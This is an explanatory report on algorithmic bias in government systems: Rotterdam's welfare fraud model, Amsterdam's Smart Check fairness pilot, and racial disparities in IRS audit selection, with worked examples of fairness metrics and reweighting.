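The details of Rotterdam's model became public because Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years requesting them. Its journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own performance evaluations, which allowed a partial audit, described in Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. In autumn 2022, facing possible court action, the city also agreed to hand over the model file.

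The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of how each input's values were distributed. The journalists found the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the page's source code. The city said that this "should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data, but they decided to keep it until they had published. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the model only six years after its launch, and that even then the journalists needed luck.

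The source code shows how the city built the model, including the threshold it used in testing, but not how the model treats women or parents, because that depends on the training data. The list of inputs helps a little, since it ranks them by importance. Age comes first with a score of 100, and being a woman is nineteenth with 9.9. But the ranking doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk score.

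*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have identified the bias before launch by comparing the model's inputs with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which has long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. The inputs include a mother's age at the birth of her first child, her number of children and the length of her current relationship. Reading the list of inputs would have taken little effort and raised the right questions, but it could not have shown how large the effects were, and some of them were hard to guess.

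Anyone with the model file can score a real or invented person and see how changing a detail affects the score. But each test needs 315 plausible values. The training data supplied those values and also showed which groups had too few examples. The copy of the data that the journalists found did not include the labels, so they could not see who had broken the rules.

### Changing one trait for everyone

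The journalists first compared the scores of real groups in the training data, such as men and women. A difference between two groups might come from the trait itself or from other things that tend to go with it. To separate the two, they ran a second test, here with sex as the example:

1. They made two copies of the training data.
2. They made everyone in the first copy a man and everyone in the second a woman, and left the other inputs alone.
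3. They ran both copies through the model, so that each person got one score as a man and one as a woman.
4. They compared the average scores, and the share of each copy above the high-risk threshold. They set this threshold at the score that separated the top tenth of the original data from the rest.

The test checks whether the following holds:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

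Here d = 1 means the model rates a person as high risk, G is the trait (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), and C is all the other characteristics, which stay the same. Some inputs had to change together because, for example, a person without children cannot be a parent. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies. They also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results.

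When only sex changed, the model was 1.25 times as likely to rate a woman high risk as a man, and the female copies scored almost 0.02 higher on average. The gap between the real men and women in the data was only about 0.01, so other differences between them partly hid the effect of sex. In the artificial data, men were slightly more likely than women to be rated high risk until the journalists held everything else constant. An auditor who compared only the overall rates in the artificial data might have concluded that the model favoured women.

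Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents were a little more than twice as likely as non-parents to be scored as high risk. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share of people above the high-risk threshold rose only from 10% to about 10.9%. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics associated with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

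Age affected the score more than any other single input. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data were also sparsest for younger people, so the model's scores for those under 27 were based on 52 cases.

About twenty of the model's inputs concerned language. People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients were almost twice as likely to be rated high risk as those who had. When the journalists changed all the inputs for Dutch proficiency together, the model rated people with poor Dutch high risk 2.22 times as often as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Language was an uneven proxy for ethnicity, however, since Turkish speakers, like Dutch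 speakers, were underrepresented in the high-risk group.

The journalists then combined traits into profiles. The model rated mothers with money problems high risk almost three times as often as men with the opposite characteristics. When every record described a migrant mother, more than 26 per cent scored above the threshold, over five times the share when every record described a single Dutch man.

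WIRED shows how this could affect one person's place on the list, where roughly everyone above position 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was at 16,815. Changing the sex to female added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959, which put the hypothetical woman at 28,717. The positions are approximate because the journalists did not have the city's real list and simulated one from the average and spread of its scores.

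### Slightly better than chance

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, about 31 in every 100 people the model selected would have broken a rule, compared with 21 in 100 selected at random.

The city also plotted the share of rule-breakers the model would catch against the share of innocent people it would flag at every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on this chart, and the model's curve was only slightly above it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the chart for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

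The city judged the model more favourably. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023), a privacy assessment for a planned successor, officials wrote that checks chosen by the model from 2018 to 2021 led the city to stop or reclaim benefits more often than random or themed checks did. They added that the staff doing the checks did not know how a person had been selected, which makes the comparison fairer. Mitchell's verdict is therefore too harsh if taken literally, because even a weak model can outperform random selection. The comparison does not settle whether the improvement justified scoring 30,000 people on their relationships and mental health.

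Officials wrongly claimed in the assessment that the successor would "by definition" be more effective than random selection because they would train it on the results of random checks. Such data are more representative, but a model trained on them can still be useless.

### The missing outcomes

The change-one-trait test shows how a trait affects the model's scores, but not whether the higher scores were justified, because that depends on how often each group broke the rules. If young recipients make more reporting errors, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. The city refused to release the labels, citing privacy, and did not say which people in the data it had selected at random. Without this information, nobody outside the city government could calculate a false positive rate or a false discovery rate for women, parents or people with poor Dutch.

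The labels would not have been conclusive either, because they partly reflect whom earlier investigators chose to check. The city had the outcomes of random checks, which would have been the best evidence if broken down by group.

The unrepresentative data also affect the size of the results. Scores in the training data tended to be higher than among recipients in general, so the journalists' threshold was probably too high. With a lower threshold, meant to approximate real conditions, nearly half of the "migrant mother" records were high risk, instead of 26 per cent. Some of the altered records may also have described improbable people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The city retrained the model every year, but the journalists tested only the version from 2020 and 2021. However, 70 per cent of that version's inputs matched those of the 2017–2018 version.

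### What the city knew

The source code contained a script to test whether the model selected people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status too often. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. But the city also said it had suspended the model because internal assessments found bias it could not remove.

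WIRED's interview with Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, largely resolves the contradiction. De Rotte said the city never ran that particular script but did run similar tests, which found some groups over- or underrepresented among the people with the highest scores. The published accounts don't date the tests, so it is unclear how long officials had known. According to WIRED, the city removed some proxies but kept using the model. The city told Lighthouse Reports it had changed the selection of inputs four times before giving up.

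In April 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), an independent body that examines the city's policies, published a critical report. Its summary, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results, and that the city had taken too few precautions. The auditors could not trace how the city had decided ethical questions about the model, and found that recipients could not see what part it had played in their selection. The summary gave no measurements of bias.

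That same year Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output" of the model. In August 2021 he sent a letter listing the inputs, which van Schie and colleagues later analysed. The letter shows that the city had removed sex and several language inputs but kept age and the number of children. The removals probably came too late to help many people, because the city had already developed the last version it used by 2020. Lighthouse Reports says the city suspended the model in the middle of 2021, while WIRED says it did so late that year.

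Secrecy kept recipients from challenging their scores, and it delayed outside measurement until the model was no longer in use. Secrecy does not explain why the city kept using the model after its own tests had shown which people it selected too often. Poor internal organisation may partly explain this, since the Court of Audit found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms.

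The city stopped work on the model's successor in 2023, when the model itself had been out of use for more than a year. Van Schie and colleagues instead write that the city discontinued the original model in 2023, after the journalists' investigation. The city had planned to train the successor only on the results of random checks, and to drop any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic. Because several weaker proxies can together reveal such a characteristic, the city also planned to test the output. If 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of the people selected should be women too.

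The journalists published in March 2023, and by the end of June the city had told the council that development was on hold. Meanwhile, Amsterdam was working on its own welfare model.

That November a committee convened by Algorithm Audit published advice on which of Rotterdam's inputs a city could acceptably use. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report that the committee accepted age but rejected sex, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness. Age had the largest effect in the journalists' tests. The committee also considered the training method too complex for a city to explain to the people the model selects.

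## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam started designing its own welfare model, Smart Check, in 2019. The childcare benefits scandal was by then national news, and officials wanted to show that a city could use machine learning on welfare applicants fairly and openly. They hired advisers, consulted welfare recipients and gave journalists nearly everything they asked for. They also tested the model for bias and found that it was biased against applicants with a migration background. After the city corrected this, the model was biased in the opposite direction in a live trial.

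According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), city officials visited every welfare applicant at home until 2007, and the city once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. By 2019, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening and send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

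### How Smart Check scored an application

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model designed so that people can see how it reaches a result. It learns a separate contribution for each input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, and adds them up. An official could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had added to the score. This was harder to see in Rotterdam's model, which used 500 decision trees.

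Smart Check had 15 inputs, including assets, income, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, as a likely proxy. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a limit to such exclusions: when an outcome's base rate differs between two groups, inputs that carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict that outcome.

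The program learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the model in its public Algorithm Register, describes the human review that followed. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model.

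### Advisers, critics and journalists

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city assessed the model's risks to privacy and human rights. In 2022 it wrote a general guide, *The Fairness Handbook*, which TU/e lists among several Dutch guides to preventing algorithmic bias.

Officials first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advises the city on welfare. The council's objections led the city to cut the number of inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's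 *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, which is an accurate but incomplete account of its role.

Journalists got information more easily in Amsterdam than in Rotterdam. When Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, the city complied at once. But city council members heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the reporters that the council was "being informed" rather than asked for a decision.

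### The first model and the caseworkers

Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly among groups.

In May 2022 Amsterdam's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It had also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

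Reading the model had not revealed any of this, although it was about as easy to interpret as machine learning models get. Nationality was not an input, so the model had no weight on it. The analysts found the bias by counting the model's mistakes in each group, which they could do because the city had applicants' nationalities on record.

The analysts also counted the caseworkers' mistakes in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but they wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, the opposite of the model's bias on both traits.

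This may not be a coincidence. If Amsterdam's caseworkers were too quick to suspect Dutch applicants and women, a model trained on their cases would favour both, by the argument in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Nobody has tested this explanation, which depends on the labels being accurate.

### Why the fairness measures disagree

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows of this table, which describe the first model. The last two follow from them.

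| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Investigation-worthy applications missed | 40.8% | 55.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants much worse as measured by the false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants whose applications had nothing wrong had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. However, a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were mistaken, so the model treated them worse as measured by the false discovery rate.

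Two of the published rows are enough to calculate the base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of the group who had done nothing wrong. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3 per cent, which leaves a base rate of 59.7 per cent. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53.0 per cent, which leaves 47.0 per cent. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries, so these rates probably describe the cases the city used for testing rather than applicants in general.

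Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the measures depend on one another. Write p for a group's base rate, FPR for its false positive rate, FDR for its false discovery rate and FNR for the share of true cases that the model misses. The wrongly flagged then make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group, and the rightly flagged make up (1 − FNR) × p. The first divided by the second must equal FDR / (1 − FDR), because both express the number of wrong flags for every right one. Rearranging gives:

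FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

This comes to about 0.44 for the non-Dutch group (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59) and about 0.26 for the Dutch group (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44). Both match the published rates.

If the city had built a model with the same false discovery rate for both groups, say 36 per cent, and it missed half the true cases in each, the last two factors in the formula would be identical. But the first would still be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants, so their false positive rates would be about 42 per cent and 25 per cent. Setting both false positive rates to 33 per cent, while still missing half the true cases, would produce false discovery rates of 31 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 43 per cent for Dutch applicants. The conflict would disappear only if the base rates were equal or the model made no mistakes.

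The result came out of the argument over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported false positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending and that the scores were equally accurate for both. On ProPublica's own figures, 37 per cent of the higher-risk labels for Black defendants were wrong, and 41 per cent of those for white defendants. Chouldechova put the base rates at 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, which made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. Amsterdam's figures have almost the same pattern.

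Both sides in the Florida dispute calculated correctly, but the company judged fairness from the viewpoint of a judge who relies on the score, and ProPublica from that of a defendant who will not reoffend. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of measure on the use, suggesting equal false positive rates for detention but noting that missed cases may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. Smart Check does not fit neatly into either category, because its flags only triggered a second look, but that look could include a home visit.

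Under the measure Amsterdam chose, the model would have met the city's standard if it wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group. But non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, against 28 per cent for Dutch ones, because people who had done nothing wrong made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but not Amsterdam's chosen standard. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in comparing the problem to whack-a-mole, where reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A model could flag 40 per cent of each group, with 15 per cent of each group flagged wrongly. Its false positive shares and false discovery rates would then be equal across groups, but it would miss 58 per cent of the true cases among non-Dutch applicants, against 47 per cent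 among Dutch applicants.

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Chouldechova warned that the Florida base rates leave out everyone who reoffended without being caught. Amsterdam's base rates depend on what city staff considered worth investigating.

### Reweighting the training data

The team expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They used reweighting, which leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more during training. Kamiran and Calders, two computer scientists, included it in their survey of ways to remove discrimination from training data. The documentation of the software library Holistic AI gives the formula:

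weight = expected frequency / observed frequency

The expected frequency is how often a combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated. In this invented example, 400 of 1,000 training cases concern people with a non-Western nationality, and staff labelled 500 of the 1,000 cases as worth investigating.

| Group and label | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
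| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, not worthy | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |

Before weighting, 60 per cent of the non-Western cases and 43 per cent of the Western cases are investigation-worthy. After weighting, both figures are 50 per cent. This makes the program less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is common among people with a non-Western nationality. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions.

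The method needs nationality only during training. In at least some cases, Chouldechova preferred to let the false discovery rates differ, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group. In Amsterdam, separate thresholds would have required looking up each applicant's nationality before deciding whether to flag the application, which is hard to reconcile with a model designed to ignore nationality.

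Reweighting balances the training data but does not show how the finished model will behave. In a worked example in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a guide to a software toolkit, reweighting reduces the difference between women's and men's chances of a high-income label from about 20 percentage points to almost zero. That difference is measured in the data, before anyone has tested a model's predictions.

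In Amsterdam's first results, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests found it 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city's bias analysis had not covered.

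Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and an informal adviser to the city, had warned officials about this sort of side effect. He wrote that a model could be balanced for migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) support his general concern, since reweighting sometimes shifted errors onto smaller groups with higher base rates. The simulations used invented populations, so they cannot show how large the effect was in Amsterdam.

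### The pilot

From June to August 2023 (April to July, according to the city's register), the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and those it flagged now went to investigators. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right.

The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch citizens. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the autumn of 2024.

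A resident who relied on the city's Algorithm Register would not learn about the results that ended the pilot. The city last changed the model's entry in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink's announcement. It lists the model as out of use, but still says that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do.

### What went wrong

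More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants. The model therefore overestimated how likely applicants were to merit investigation, and at a threshold of 0.56 it flagged too many of them. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias. The city's reweighting may have overcorrected. The city calculated the weights from past investigations, in which non-Western applicants had more investigation-worthy cases. If the groups differed less among the applicants of summer 2023, the weights would have been too strong, at the expense of Dutch applicants. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) deals with this kind of problem, in which base rates within groups change after training. Overcorrection would not explain the bias against women,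 though, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

The labels may be another source of bias. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" in different ways. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, as caseworkers had. City employees decided in both cases whether a flag was justified. If they were more lenient towards those two groups, more of the groups' flags would count as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them.

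Part of the reversal may also have been noise. Suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications and was wrong about 80 of them, and that half the applicants were women. If 44 of the people wrongly flagged were women and 36 were men, the gap would match the reported 22 per cent, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The real number of flags may have been higher, but a three-month pilot provided little data for judging bias against several groups at once. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue testing for another 12 months.

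### Tests that the city ran for journalists

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' data, so the journalists wrote their own tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and sent back totals. The totals covered sex, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, for the model before and after reweighting. The figures in the fairness table above come from this exchange, which Lighthouse Reports believes was the first of its kind.

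Statistics Netherlands had done something similar with DUO's records, but it had no stake in the result. Amsterdam was testing its own system, so the journalists had to trust that the totals were genuine. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. However, the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain.

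Even so, the arrangement uncovered the bias against parents, which the city's own analysis had missed. Such independent checks are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have written much about algorithmic systems in welfare and employment but have independently evaluated comparatively few that were in use.

### What the participants concluded

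The project cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the people involved drew different conclusions from it. De Koning thought the model could still be improved. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had helped design it, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

De Zwart thinks the idea was wrong from the start, because the city used data on past behaviour to judge people whose future behaviour it could not predict. He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly against judging such systems mainly by differences between groups. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, and argues that people often need a proper explanation and a chance to appeal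 more than another bias audit. The Participation Council's main objection was of this type. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, scoring all of them may be disproportionate even when errors are spread evenly across groups.

Openness probably helped to end Smart Check quickly, although it did not keep bias out of the system. Groot Wassink told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Rotterdam's officials also found that their model selected some groups too often, but they kept using it while they adjusted it. Amsterdam's officials had publicly promised to test for bias, which made a bad result harder to accept. That promise would have meant little if they hadn't also counted the mistakes by group.

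Applications went back to the caseworkers, though the city had measured their bias against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

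## How the US tax agency chose whom to audit

Amsterdam could check its model for bias because it had applicants' nationalities on file. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record race or use it to choose which tax returns to audit. Yet in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. The version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 gives the same estimate. Results were similar for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

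### A tax credit with complicated rules

Most of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. It goes to about 31 million households and costs $64 billion a year. If the credit is larger than the tax a worker owes, the government pays the worker the difference. In 2014 the maximum credit was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more.

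A child counts only if the child is related to the claimant and lives with them for more than half the year. Someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. By most estimates, about a quarter of the money is paid in error, and many observers blame these rules.

About 19 per cent of taxpayers claimed the earned income tax credit in 2014, but in recent years claimants' returns have made up 40 per cent or more of individual audits. Elzayn and colleagues trace this to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration promised Republicans stricter enforcement to save the credit's funding. The IRS conducts nearly all these audits by post and usually holds back the refund until the audit is over. A claimant who does not reply in time generally loses the credit.

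A program called the Dependent Database picked about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. It applies rules and risk scores to each return and to other records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions, and no examiner reviews its choices. FedScoop reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, classes the program as "first-wave" AI because it consists of expert knowledge that people encoded in a computer.

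### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers worked with anonymised data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. Treasury economists, who could see names and addresses, first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Their method starts from the share of Black people in the population and adjusts it for the taxpayer's first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). With B = 1 for a Black person and B = 0 for anyone else, the odds are:

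odds = Pr(B=1) / Pr(B=0) × Pr(F|B=1) / Pr(F|B=0) × Pr(S|B=1) / Pr(S|B=0) × Pr(G|B=1) / Pr(G|B=0)

About 12 per cent of Americans are Black. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is three times as common, and Black people are twice as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. The odds that the taxpayer is Black are then 0.12 / 0.88 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 1.64, or a probability of 62 per cent.

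A taxpayer with a 62 per cent probability of being Black cannot be placed in either group with certainty, so the researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways and expected the true figure to lie between the results. For the lower estimate, they counted this taxpayer as 0.62 of a Black taxpayer and 0.38 of a non-Black one, then compared the groups' average audit rates. This method mixes some members of each group into the other, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

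The upper estimate comes from fitting a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then taking the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. This can exaggerate the gap if people in mostly Black neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason, such as low income, because the difference attributed to race then includes those extra audits.

Write D for the true gap, Y for whether the IRS audited someone (1 or 0) and b for the estimated probability that the person is Black. Then:

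lower estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

upper estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The true gap therefore lies between the estimates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often. Second, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often.

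North Carolina's voter register records race for many voters, and the researchers matched it to about 2.5 million taxpayers. Both conditions held there, and data from six other states gave similar results. The lower national estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The upper estimate of the gap was 1.34 points.

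The formula assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, and 27 per cent of returns lacked at least one of the three. The results barely changed when the researchers left out those returns, or when they estimated race from neighbourhood alone, which avoids the assumption. They also cite a separate team that found the gap in a national sample of people living in tax-subsidised apartments. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but errors in guessing race seem unlikely to have produced all of it.

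Another objection is that an agency able to estimate race could start using the estimates to choose whom to audit. Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, responded in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden that the IRS used the estimates only to study past audits, and that they "have not been and will not be used" to select individual taxpayers (*Werfel, Wyden Discuss Fixing Racial Disparities in Audit Rates*, Tax Notes, 2023). No technical barrier enforces this promise, since the IRS will always have the names and addresses it can use to estimate race. But refusing to estimate race would not have protected Black taxpayers, because the gap in audit rates arose without any such estimates.

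*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies a related approach to tax returns to study who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction. This approach can measure the gap for a group that the researcher names in advance, unlike the clustering tool that Holstege and colleagues tried on Dutch student data.

### What the program was looking for

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates in the researchers' main breakdown. About 70 per cent of the gap arose among EITC claimants, because the IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants. The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependants, at more than four percentage points.

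The amount of unpaid tax did not explain the gap in audit rates either. Black claimants had underreported somewhat more overall, but among people who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

Two invented claimants show how the choice of prediction target could matter. Mr Hill claims a son, but the boy may have spent most of the year with his mother. Ms Lane, a self-employed builder, may have left so much income off her tax return that she appears to qualify for the credit.

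| | Mr Hill | Ms Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Credit overclaimed, if wrong | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Other tax unpaid, if wrong | $0 | $9,000 |
| Expected credit overclaim | $1,800 | $800 |
| Expected total underreporting | $1,800 | $4,400 |

A program that looks for any underreporting picks Mr Hill, and so does one that looks for overclaimed credits. A program that looks for the largest total of unpaid money picks Ms Lane.

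Suppose there are 100 returns like Mr Hill's and 100 like Ms Lane's, and the agency can audit 100 in total. Black taxpayers filed 60 of the returns like Mr Hill's and 20 of those like Ms Lane's. If the program selects returns by overclaimed credits, the agency audits those like Mr Hill's, which covers 75 per cent of the Black taxpayers (60 of 80) and 33 per cent of the others (40 of 120). If the program selects returns by total underreporting, the agency audits those like Ms Lane's, which covers 25 per cent of the Black taxpayers (20 of 80) and 67 per cent of the others (80 of 120). The agency has the same information about each return in both cases.

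*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the algorithmic part of IRS selection has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. For the EITC audits, Elzayn and colleagues found evidence that the racial gap in audit rates depended on whether the program looked only for overclaimed credits or for all unpaid tax. They also found evidence that the gap did not come from predicting the amount of credits overclaimed instead of whether a taxpayer had overclaimed at all.

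### Simulating other ways to choose

Ordinary audits cannot show what another program would have found, because nobody knows what was wrong with the returns the IRS left alone. But the IRS also checks about 14,000 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. The researchers pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and treated the EITC returns among them as a small population with known underreporting. They ranked those returns in several ways and each time selected the top 1.45 per cent, the real audit rate for claimants.

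The rows marked "true" show the effect of a target if the IRS could predict it without error. All the audit rates use the lower estimate of the gap.

| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
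| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The real program is confidential, so the simulation is indirect evidence about it. But public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, and ranking by predicted credit overclaims almost reproduces the actual audit rates.

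What the algorithm is built to predict affects the racial gap because groups of taxpayers misreport different things. By the lower estimate, 27 per cent of Black claimants claimed a child they were not entitled to claim, compared with 16 per cent of non-Black claimants. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates, combined with the rules on unmarried partners, partly explain this difference. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately non-Black.

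If the IRS switched to targeting total underreporting, it would audit other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. This is partly because other claimants owe more of the largest unpaid sums, but with perfect information the ratio would be only 2.2. Prediction errors therefore exaggerate the difference between the groups under both targets, but in opposite directions.

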